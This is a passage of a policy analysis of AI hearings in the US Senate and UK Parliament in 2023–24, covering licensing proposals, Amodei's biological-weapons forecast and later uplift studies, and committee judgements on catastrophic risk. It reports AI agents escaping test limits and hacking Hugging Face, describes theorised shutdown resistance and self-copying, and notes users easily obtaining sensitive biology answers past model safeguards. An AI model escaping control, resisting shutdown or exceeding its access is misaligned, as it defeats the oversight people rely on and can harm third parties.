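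Critics outside the hearing were harsher. That week, Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns against regulation generally, argued in *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* that licences would raise the cost of entering the market and help China catch up. In Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski said she was "a little perplexed" by Altman's proposal because it did not map onto existing laws. The article also criticised Altman for not explaining how the scheme would work.

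Altman's threshold partly answers the objection about competition, because a startup building a modest product would need no licence. But startups trying to build models as capable as OpenAI's would need one, and those are the startups that could threaten OpenAI. Still, if the most capable models are the dangerous ones, any sensible licence has to cover them, whoever proposes it. OpenAI stood to gain from licensing, but that doesn't show that the danger was invented. Marcus, who had criticised OpenAI for becoming largely beholden to Microsoft, told the senators that, sitting beside Altman, he could plainly see that Altman's fears were sincere.

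### The framework of September 2023

In early September Blumenthal and Hawley published a bipartisan framework for an AI law. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal called it a "milestone". CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the framework's five parts: licensing under an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harms, national security and international competition, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

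DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or "high risk" AI models* (2023) quotes the senators' wording on who would need a licence. That wording combined ideas that the May witnesses had presented as competing.

| Proposal | What the licence would cover |
|---|---|
| Altman, in writing | Models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities" (licence or registration) |
| Altman, answering Ossoff | Models that can manipulate people or help create biological agents, or models above a set amount of computing power |
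| Montgomery, answering Graham | Possibly some tools |
| Marcus, in writing | All generative AI systems in public use |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)", or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition |

The first half of the senators' definition is close to Altman's idea, but it replaces his capability threshold with an example, OpenAI's current product. He had told Hirono that licences were not for today's models. The second half follows IBM's focus on risky uses but requires a licence for them, which Montgomery had not asked for. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, the framework also included the private right of action that she had asked the senators to leave out, and it stated that Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for what users post, does not cover AI.

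There is fairly good evidence that the hearings changed Blumenthal's mind. In his opening remarks in May, before any witness had spoken, he listed testing, disclosure, access for researchers, limits on use and legal liability, but not licences or a new agency. By September both were at the top of his list. The framework also included registration, which Altman had suggested as an alternative. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) describes a requirement that companies register with the oversight body.

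The case that the idea came from Altman in particular is weaker. Americans for Prosperity noted that Graham had suggested similar licensing at another Judiciary hearing shortly before. Welch had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the previous year. In June, CSET's executive director told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software, and the subcommittee held another hearing in July. Blumenthal had also talked to Altman privately before the May hearing, so even if the idea came from Altman, it may not have reached legislators through his testimony.

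Several claims from the May hearing are missing from the framework. None of its five headings covers models that copy themselves, and Blumenthal did not mention such models when he summarised it. He said the framework did not deal directly with job losses. He also recalled asking Altman in May about his greatest fear, but he repeated his own nightmare of mass unemployment and left out Altman's answer.

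### Microsoft and Nvidia respond

Blumenthal gave that summary on 12 September, when the subcommittee heard from Microsoft president Brad Smith, Nvidia chief scientist William Dally and Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025).

Smith backed the framework in language close to its own, asking for an independent agency and for licences for "advanced AI models and uses in high-risk scenarios". In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), he called the framework "a strong and positive step". He also proposed safety brakes for AI that controls critical infrastructure such as the electricity grid, comparing them to the circuit breakers in a house. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, so two companies with a shared interest in licensing now supported it.

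Dally accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need licences, a position nearer to IBM's than to Altman's. He rejected the fear behind Altman's proposal, calling uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality" because an AI program is limited by its training and inputs and people will always decide how much power to give it. He cited no test or study in his opening statement. His argument also does not resolve the main worry, since people could give a system more power than they can safely take back. Smith also used the phrase "science fiction", but he concluded that the country needed safety rules so that such threats would remain so.

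OpenAI and Nvidia also disagreed about hardware. In May Altman had said the small number of competitive AI chips gave the United States a way to set standards that other countries would have to follow. Nvidia's Dally told the senators that no country or company controlled a chokepoint in AI development. Nvidia sold the chips, and a government that saw them as a chokepoint would have a reason to restrict its sales.

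Blumenthal said he hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but no licensing law passed that year. The framework was a statement of principles, not a bill, so no committee could amend or vote on it. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still described the framework as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from September 2024. By 2025 Altman had turned against requiring government approval before a company releases a model.

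One part did become a bill when Blumenthal and Hawley introduced legislation to deny AI companies immunity under Section 230, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the September hearing. Hawley had told Marcus in May that such a law would be easy to write. Unlike a licence, it needed no new agency or capability threshold.

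## US Senate, July 2023: the warning about biological weapons

On 25 July 2023, Blumenthal's subcommittee held the second of the six hearings that Leach studied. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on the neural networks behind modern AI; and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. All three warned of catastrophe, but only Amodei gave senators a forecast specific enough to check.

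### What Amodei claimed

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted AI risks into three periods. Bias and misinformation were already present. In two to three years, people might misuse systems that had become much better at science. Later, systems that act on their own might become hard to control. He asked the senators to focus on the middle period, and above all on biology.

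He wrote that current models could fill in some of the harder steps in producing a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". His extrapolation to the models expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that they would fill in all the missing steps, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Many more people would then be technically able to carry out a large-scale attack.

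Amodei dropped the condition about guardrails from this claim in his opening statement. He raised a similar condition at the end, when Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do. He said he would target 2025 or 2026, "maybe even some chance of 2024", and that without restraints on AI systems "we're going to have a really bad time".

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), posted the day after the hearing, describes the testing behind the claim. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months trying to get harmful information out of a model that lacked the public version's monitoring. They sometimes got accurate, expert-level answers, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that an unprotected model could help a malicious person more than the internet alone, but that the effect was "likely small today". It kept the details secret because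 they were sensitive, and Amodei offered senators private briefings.

Anthropic had not yet measured that effect. In the same post, it listed comparing a model with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run, so its view of what AI added beyond the internet rested on expert judgement.

The forecast also depended on how fast models would improve. Amodei wrote that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates mean that the combined inputs to a model grow roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or between about 180 and 8,000 times over three years. But Amodei didn't give the senators the figures they most needed, on how skill in biology grows with those inputs.

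No witness challenged him. Bengio and Russell both raised biological misuse in their written testimony, but they relied on the same two papers, so their testimony was not independent support. One paper described an exercise in which students at MIT got worrying answers about pathogens from chatbots within an hour. The exercise had no comparison group working without chatbots. The other described a specialised drug-discovery program, not a chatbot, that proposed 40,000 molecules it predicted to be toxic when its makers reversed its aim. In 2026, MIT Technology Review put that figure in the headline of a Japanese article on AI and biological weapons, *AIが生物兵器を生む日*.

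### Bengio and Russell on loss of control

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) estimated that AI could match people on most cognitive tasks within a few years to a couple of decades, down from his earlier estimate of a few decades to a century. He wrote that loss of control could then emerge "in as little as a few years".

Developers give a system a goal but cannot specify everything they want, much as a contract cannot cover every circumstance. A capable system may then meet the goal as stated without doing what the developers intended. It may also infer that it cannot reach the goal if it is switched off, and so resist shutdown. If it is also better than people at programming and persuasion, it could copy itself to other computers, earn money online and pay people to help it.

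He gave present-day examples for the first part of the argument, such as chatbots that insulted users and face-recognition software that worked worse on Black people. His evidence for resistance to being switched off was theoretical work, with no observed case. For the last part, he asked whether it would be impossible for such a system to copy itself or manipulate an election, and answered that strong guarantees of impossibility are hard to give. This is a reasonable way to argue for caution, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the danger is small.

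Bengio acknowledged a lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks, but he was less careful in the hearing. He told Blumenthal that, by his calculations, good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of 100". He did not present the calculations, and nobody asked for them.

Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, asked how people can keep power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves. He quoted Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control. Russell was concerned about systems that pursue badly chosen objectives. He told the senators that social media algorithms, trained to maximise clicks, had learned to get them by manipulating users. Language models troubled him more, because they learn by imitating human writing and may pick up human goals. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told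 a New York Times journalist at length that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

The chatbot behaved oddly in the Bing conversation, but the conversation cannot show whether it had a goal or was copying the style of a love letter. Russell conceded that researchers had no way to find out what objectives a language model had formed.

He also gave evidence of AI's limits. His research group had shown that an average player could beat supposedly superhuman Go programs by playing in an unusual style. He doubted that more data and computing power alone would produce AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and he listed several breakthroughs still needed. He wanted governments to prepare anyway, because breakthroughs can come suddenly. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

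Both professors asked for stronger measures than Amodei did. Russell wanted a compulsory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and forced recalls of systems that break the rules, for instance by helping terrorists build biological weapons. Bengio wanted licences, and strict requirements or bans on highly advanced systems built with methods that may give them goals of their own. He named reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. AI companies were already using a form of it to make chatbots' answers more acceptable. Amodei mainly asked for compulsory safety tests before release, though he wrote that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary.

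### What the senators asked

The hearing lasted two and a quarter hours. Five senators attended and four asked questions, in nine turns:

| Turn | Senator | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blumenthal | Threats to the 2024 election |
| 2 | Hawley | Google's stake in Anthropic |
| 3 | Klobuchar | Election deepfakes, phone scams, researchers' access to social media data |
| 4 | Blackburn | Privacy, musicians' and authors' rights |
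| 5 | Blumenthal | Lawsuits, elections, countermeasures against superhuman AI |
| 6 | Hawley | Chips and Taiwan, low-paid workers in Kenya |
| 7 | Blumenthal | Foreign competitors, "safety brakes", reporting of failures |
| 8 | Hawley | The witnesses' main recommendations, payment for personal data |
| 9 | Blumenthal | Who should test models for biological dangers, open-source models |

Only Blumenthal asked directly about either of the gravest dangers, loss of control and biological weapons. He asked three questions about loss of control: whether countermeasures were possible, whether the law should require a "safety brake" (a way to shut systems down), and how Auto-GPT related to such a brake. He asked one question about biological weapons, whether the law should set qualifications for testers. No senator asked Amodei how he knew that models would fill in the missing steps by 2026, or how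 much a model added beyond what a library and a search engine provide.

Blumenthal had read the written statements and raised the forecast in his opening remarks, before Amodei spoke. He said that "a number of you" put the most severe biological dangers two years away. Only Amodei had given that kind of date, and he had written two to three years. Later Blumenthal said that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away and could create a pandemic virus on its own. This combined Amodei's forecast about people misusing AI with the professors' fear of AI acting by itself. Bengio answered that superhuman AI might take a few years or a couple of decades. Amodei also distinguished between these risks, and said systems like Auto-GPT were "not particularly effective" yet.

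Journalists focused on the warning about biological weapons, as in Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023), although it took up little of the questioning. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office instead began its account, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, with election security. Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), highlighted supply chains, jobs sent abroad and large technology companies' role in smaller AI firms.

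### How the forecast held up

Researchers soon ran the comparison that Anthropic had put on its list. They use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet alone.

In January 2024 Christopher Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, published an exercise in which about a dozen small teams planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and the scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. RAND was unlikely to be playing down the danger, since its chief executive had raised similar concerns in the Senate in March 2023.

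OpenAI published a larger test the same month. The company randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. Gary Marcus, who testified in May 2023, argued that OpenAI's threshold for statistical significance was too strict and that the result was more worrying than the company suggested. Even so, the two studies make Amodei's "some chance of 2024" look too early.

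Companies changed their own assessments in 2025. In May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. It said it could not rule out that the model had reached the dangerous level, but did not claim that it had. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's trials with novices contributed to the decision, because they had shown notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons. They add that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, often eight to ten. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent.

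The best laboratory test ran that summer, through Amodei's two-year mark. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that model part of what a virologist does. The researchers, who had registered their plan in advance, gave 77 participants leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial came close to the case in Amodei's warning, a capable model with few guardrails.

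Four people with AI and five without it completed the main sequence of tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a disadvantage) to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, though a very large one is unlikely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it had.

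Results were very different when novices answered questions at a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. They also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them well. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

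In the 2025 trial, the models often gave participants wrong advice, which may be why help on paper did not become success in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth author (2026), from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, found this in the trial's transcripts and report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. If wrong advice held the novices back, the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date. The usual explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing the work. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that lack of laboratory experience was a weak protection to begin with.

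Better advice does not prove that a new trial would end differently, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of this size with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans but did no laboratory work. Reflection calls the result statistically insignificant and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. It compared its model with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, rather than with the internet alone. That is a sensible way to measure what one more release adds, but it would miss any danger the two models share.

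Trained people may be a bigger worry than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that calls the laboratory evidence mixed, suggests that users with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). These scientists already had training, so the cases are poor evidence that AI would let many more people attempt an attack.

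Amodei's three-year forecast period ended in July 2026. He was broadly right about knowledge, since by then novices with AI could outperform experts without it on difficult written questions. The evidence does not show that models could supply "all the missing pieces", because the only large laboratory trial found little effect and it tested models from the start of that period. He forecast a "substantial risk" without guardrails, and some companies added them, so almost any outcome short of a clear failure of the models would fit his forecast. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was still saying that AI could change the threat, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

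### The executive order and the Romney bill

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, three months after the hearing. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, including any on whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop. It also set a much lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data and told agencies to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. An executive order binds federal agencies without a vote in Congress, so it falls outside the stages of uptake for a bill. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

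The hearing was probably not the reason the order covered biology. The commitments the White House announced four days before the hearing already included biosecurity testing. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had recently briefed government officials, all of whom found its results disquieting. So the administration had heard the claim in private, and his public testimony was part of a wider effort to spread it.

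The claim kept circulating in the Senate. At Schumer's December forum on "doomsday scenarios", Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, reported that the consultancy Gryphon Scientific had been testing leading models for biological misuse since February. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, reused part of his July testimony for the same forum.

In April 2024 Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King published a framework on extreme AI risks. It covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, but not loss of control. It would have required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their plans, build in safeguards, and get a licence before release. In December the four senators, joined by Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American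 Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The Congress ended two weeks later without acting on the bill, and Romney retired from the Senate.

The framework's four threats cover the same four fields Amodei named in July 2023: cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and "especially biology". The match is weak evidence of influence because security officials had long grouped chemical, biological and nuclear weapons together, and the executive order had also covered cyberattacks. None of the four original sponsors sat on the Judiciary Committee. They could have read the hearing record, but the private briefings, the executive order and the December forum are at least as likely to have been their source.

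The claim first became law in California, which enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. New York enacted a similar law that December. Neither sets a federal standard, and California's law mostly relies on companies to choose their own safeguards. Gounder noted in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked the five worrying cases voluntarily and that no legal guardrails existed against such use.

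### Why misuse found sponsors first

Senators may have followed the evidence. Experts could already test what a chatbot knew about biology in 2023, whereas Bengio and Russell had theory, analogies and one strange conversation. But Romney and his colleagues published their framework less than three months after the RAND and OpenAI studies had found no significant uplift, when senators guided by evidence might have hesitated.

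Familiarity with this kind of threat explains more. A biological attack has a human culprit, and the government already has laws, agencies and classified briefings for dealing with such attacks. Anthropic pointed out the day after the hearing that national security was an area governments were "naturally familiar with". Reed, one of the four sponsors, chaired the Armed Services Committee. A senator who wanted to act on loss of control would first have had to persuade colleagues that a program might resist being switched off, and then decide which agency should handle it.

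The witnesses also ranked the dangers for the senators. Amodei wrote that long-term risks were "hard to approach from a policy perspective" and that it might be best to address them indirectly, using nearer dangers as practice. He had a point, since the same tests could later cover a system's ability to escape control, as he proposed. Still, a senator who followed his advice would have started with biology. His company said it had already put safeguards against biological misuse into its model, while Bengio was telling the same senators that no advanced system was demonstrably safe against loss of control.

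The gap was narrower outside Congress. Biden's executive order included the ability to evade human control among the dangers that defined a powerful model, and California's law treats a model escaping its developer's control as a catastrophic risk. The Senate took until September 2025, when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill for government testing of advanced AI for dangers including loss of control. A year later, senators heard testimony about AI agents that had got into other people's computers.

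## UK Parliament, 2023–24: two committees weigh catastrophic risk

Senators never asked Amodei how he had arrived at his forecast. In Britain, two select committees, one in the House of Commons and one in the unelected House of Lords, did try to judge how likely an AI catastrophe was and how much government attention it deserved. Both took evidence from the government's science department, the Information Commissioner's Office, the Financial Conduct Authority and the cybersecurity firm NCC Group, and both told ministers to concentrate on more immediate dangers. The Lords committee was more dismissive of the largest risks, but it also asked for specific new powers over the riskiest models.

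### Two inquiries

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by the Conservative former minister Greg Clark, opened its inquiry in October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT came out. The committee heard from 33 oral witnesses, according to its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). They included ministers, officials, AI researchers, businesses, civil society groups and people whose professions AI was affecting.

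The Lords Communications and Digital Committee, chaired by another Conservative, Baroness Stowell, began its inquiry in July 2023 and studied only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It heard 41 expert witnesses and took advice from Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, according to its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Stowell said in the opening session that the inquiry would cover the next three years and look at "the here and now" (transcript on the UK Parliament website).

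| | Commons | Lords |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI governance in general | Large language models over three years |
| Final report | May 2024 | February 2024 |
| Oral witnesses | 33 | 41 |
| Written evidence | More than 100 submissions | More than 900 pages |
| Existential risk | Not an immediate concern, but not to be ignored | Almost certainly not within three years, very probably not within ten |
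| New law | Be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments fail | Mandatory tests for the riskiest models, but no broad law on language models |

In January 2023, Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Oxford, told MPs that superhuman AI could kill everyone, and his colleague Michael Osborne compared the danger to nuclear weapons. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report published that August, listed an "existential challenge" as one of twelve for policymakers, but attributed the fear to "some people" without endorsing it.

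MPs also heard a calmer view. Committee member Stephen Metcalfe recalled that Randall Davis of MIT had told them during a visit to Boston that almost all the necessary regulation already existed. Metcalfe concluded that AI was a tool and that legislators should remember this.

In the final report, the existential challenge again came last of the twelve challenges. MPs concluded that the risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored", and that policy should focus mainly on the present. Their summary did not estimate the risk's probability. This cautious position is hard to fault, but it gave ministers little to act on.

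### How the Lords rated the danger

Peers defined catastrophe more precisely, using the scale in the government's National Risk Register, which sets the threshold at more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in damage. They treated existential risk, a threat to human life worldwide, as a separate category.

They judged catastrophes of the first kind "not likely within three years" but said nobody could rule them out. They described three ways one might happen:

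- A model could help someone release a biological or chemical agent. The evidence included the MIT student exercise that Bengio and Russell had cited to the Senate.
- AI agents could carry out cyberattacks while improving and copying themselves. Peers cited tests suggesting that agents could not yet do this.
- A model connected to the electricity grid or another essential service could fail suddenly, and engineers might struggle to find the fault. Peers offered no example of this with a language model.

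The Lords committee based its overall judgement that catastrophe was unlikely within three years on one panel of witnesses and five written submissions. Three of the submissions came from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and the other two from the science department and the Royal Academy of Engineering. The developers knew their systems best, but they also had a reason to reassure Parliament.

Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told peers that experts had agreed on warning signs for pandemics but not for catastrophic AI risks. This was the best reason to doubt a reassuring forecast, since the forecasters did not know what the early signs would look like. The committee called the gap an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the government's AI Safety Institute to publish warning signs as an immediate priority.

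The main exchange on existential risk took place on 19 September 2023 between Stuart Russell, who had testified to the US Senate in July, and Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor and chief scientist of Cohere, which sells language models. According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Blunsom did not see a strong existential risk from language models or think they required a national response on the level of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change.

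Russell thought current models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle", and that the largest missing piece was long-term planning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could look 60 to 80 moves ahead. A robot that sends its motors 1,000 commands a second would plan less than a tenth of a second ahead with the same number of steps. People avoid this problem by choosing a large action first, such as going to a meeting, and filling in the smaller steps later.

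Some of Russell's colleagues thought there might be only five years to prepare before researchers worked out the missing pieces. Russell was more conservative, but he could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20 years.

Blunsom and Russell disagreed less about the models of 2023 than about what to assess. Blunsom was assessing language models, while Russell was assessing what researchers might build with them. The inquiry's terms favoured Blunsom's approach because they covered language models over three years.

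Peers concluded that existential risks were "almost certain" not to materialise within three years and "highly likely" not to within a decade. Besides the Russell exchange, they cited surveys in which industry respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had told them that current capabilities were "meaningfully different" from those a global disaster would require.

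The committee's wording resembles the scale that British intelligence analysts use, on which "highly likely" means roughly 80–90% and a "remote chance" means at most about 5%. On that scale, the ten-year finding would leave a 10–20% chance of a threat to human life worldwide by 2034, which the committee presumably did not mean, because it also described the risk as a remote chance. But it put no percentages on these words, so a minister could not tell how worried to be.

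The executive summary, which most ministers and journalists read first, went further than the evidence by calling wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". The chapter said only that the committee hoped such concerns would decline and that the government had a duty to monitor all eventualities.

The forecast's three years end in February 2027. By December 2026 no known AI disaster on the committee's catastrophic scale had hit the UK, so that part of the forecast looks right so far. But the reasons behind it have weakened, because in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

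### Had ministers become too narrow?

The Lords committee also argued that government attention was shifting "too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety", and described how this had happened during 2023. In March the government announced a taskforce to build British AI capability. In July it disbanded the AI Council, which advised it on growth and adoption as well as risk. In September it renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the advisory board of its data ethics centre also ended. In November it held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute.

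Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told peers that the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. She thought its earlier work on skills, business adoption and help for disrupted industries was slipping. The Open Data Institute, a nonprofit, said big technology companies had largely shaped the view of risk on the summit's agenda.

Part of the committee's case was economic. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai said the skills that AI safety needed often came from work on commercial models. The Royal Academy of Engineering warned that Britain would lose influence over international standards if it did not develop the technology itself. These are good reasons to fund both safety work and commercial development, but they don't show that the government had overestimated the danger.

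One passage of the report changed the meaning of Russell's testimony. He had complained that developers built their systems first and tried to make them safe afterwards, instead of designing "safe AI systems" from the start. He wanted regulators to refuse systems whose makers could not prove them safe, as they do with nuclear plants. The committee cited him when it questioned the focus on making "AI systems safe" rather than encouraging responsible innovation, which is close to the opposite of his point. A later chapter reported his argument accurately.

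McLean replied that the government's work remained balanced despite the change in public rhetoric. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, told peers that the national security challenge had "a certain urgency" and that the government should deal with it before really starting to think about opportunities. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, conceded that the tone had veered between innovation and risk.

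The budgets partly support McLean. By the committee's own figures, the Safety Institute was to receive about £400 million through the end of the decade, while the government had announced £1.4 billion for computing power. The comparison is rough because some of that computing was also meant for safety research, but the spending does not look like that of a government interested only in catastrophe.

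The loss of the advisory boards is harder to explain. Camrose told the Lords that the government had disbanded them to become more agile. Emran Mian, a senior official in the same department, told the Commons that the ethics centre's board members had reached the end of their terms. Clark replied that it was normal to replace them.

### The dispute over regulatory capture

The charge of narrowness was connected to a worry about who was giving the advice. Marcus had warned senators that AI companies might come to control their own regulator. Peers thought such capture could also happen without lobbying, because officials who lacked technical knowledge would depend on a small group of industry experts and start to think like them.

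Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, warned that speculative claims about AI risk would shield a "government-protected cartel" from competition. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, saw a very serious danger of regulatory capture. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said large companies might distract policymakers with "far-off, improbable risks".

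Stowell later used almost the same words as the institute. *Large language models and generative AI*, Whittaker's note for the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes Stowell's warning against too much caution over "far-off and improbable risks". Her committee had cited the article containing the institute's phrase, so the similarity is fairly good evidence that the critics influenced how she described the problem. It is weaker evidence that they changed her mind, since she had chosen a near-term focus at the first session.

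Andreessen Horowitz had its own interest, because it invests in AI companies that would benefit from light rules. Russell told peers that technology lobbyists had spent 50 years successfully resisting almost every law that would directly affect their business models, and that the industry treated the claim that regulation stifles innovation as a mantra. Companies can gain from exaggerating a danger, if the resulting rules keep out rivals, or from playing it down, if that prevents any rules. The committee acknowledged both possibilities, but its recommendations on capture dealt mostly with the first.

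The Lords committee asked the science department to test new policies for their effect on competition, invite outside criticism and consult on proposed technical standards. It also wanted more openness about conflicts of interest. Hogarth had invested in AI companies before he took charge of the taskforce, and the government said he would sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The committee stressed that nothing suggested a link between his investments and government policy, but it wanted a public statement within six months of any such appointment confirming that the safeguards were complete.

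The peers still recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact" models, and called it naive to rely on voluntary agreements in the long term. Under their proposal, the government could suspend a release, recall a model or order websites to remove it. Russell had asked for a power of recall, though the committee also cited written evidence from Reset, a technology policy campaign group, when it discussed the gap in the law. The peers thought broad legislation on language models was premature, but did not explain how the government would get these powers without a new law.

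Some members of the House still thought Parliament was doing too little. In the November 2024 debate on the report, Lord Strasburger praised it but said he was "deeply worried" about the breakneck pace of development without any meaningful attempt at regulation, except possibly in the EU. His speech is in Hansard, the official record of debates, under *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

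### How officials presented the summit

On 8 November 2023, six days after the Bletchley summit ended, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Mian and Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the summit as the prime minister's representative. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) is the transcript.

Clifford thought the risk from current models was relatively low, and he justified the summit by pointing to the next generation. He said GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and that companies would spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models they released in 2024. He added that nobody, including the developers, could predict what those models would be able to do. This is a stronger argument for testing than for alarm, and he mostly used it to argue for testing.

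He listed four achievements beyond getting AI safety onto the international agenda. All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, had signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They had agreed to a scientific report with Bengio as chair. Nine AI companies had accepted that governments would test their next models for extreme risks before release. Two more summits would follow, in South Korea and France.

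China did not join the testing agreement. Clifford said this had always been the plan, because Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets and the tests would require close cooperation on security.

MPs were more interested in what the summit had left out. Clark asked whether biased algorithmic decisions counted as a safety risk, and Clifford said they did. He mentioned a demonstration at the summit in which a model gave less ambitious advice to a user who seemed to be working class. Mian said critics had "massively oversold" the split between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction.

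Clark then asked why the United States was already giving its agencies detailed instructions on AI while Britain relied on existing regulators. His committee had called for a narrow AI bill, but the previous day's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, did not include one. Mian said the government had no current plans to legislate because it had not seen evidence that regulators lacked powers. But when Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes from disrupting an election, Mian could not tell him.

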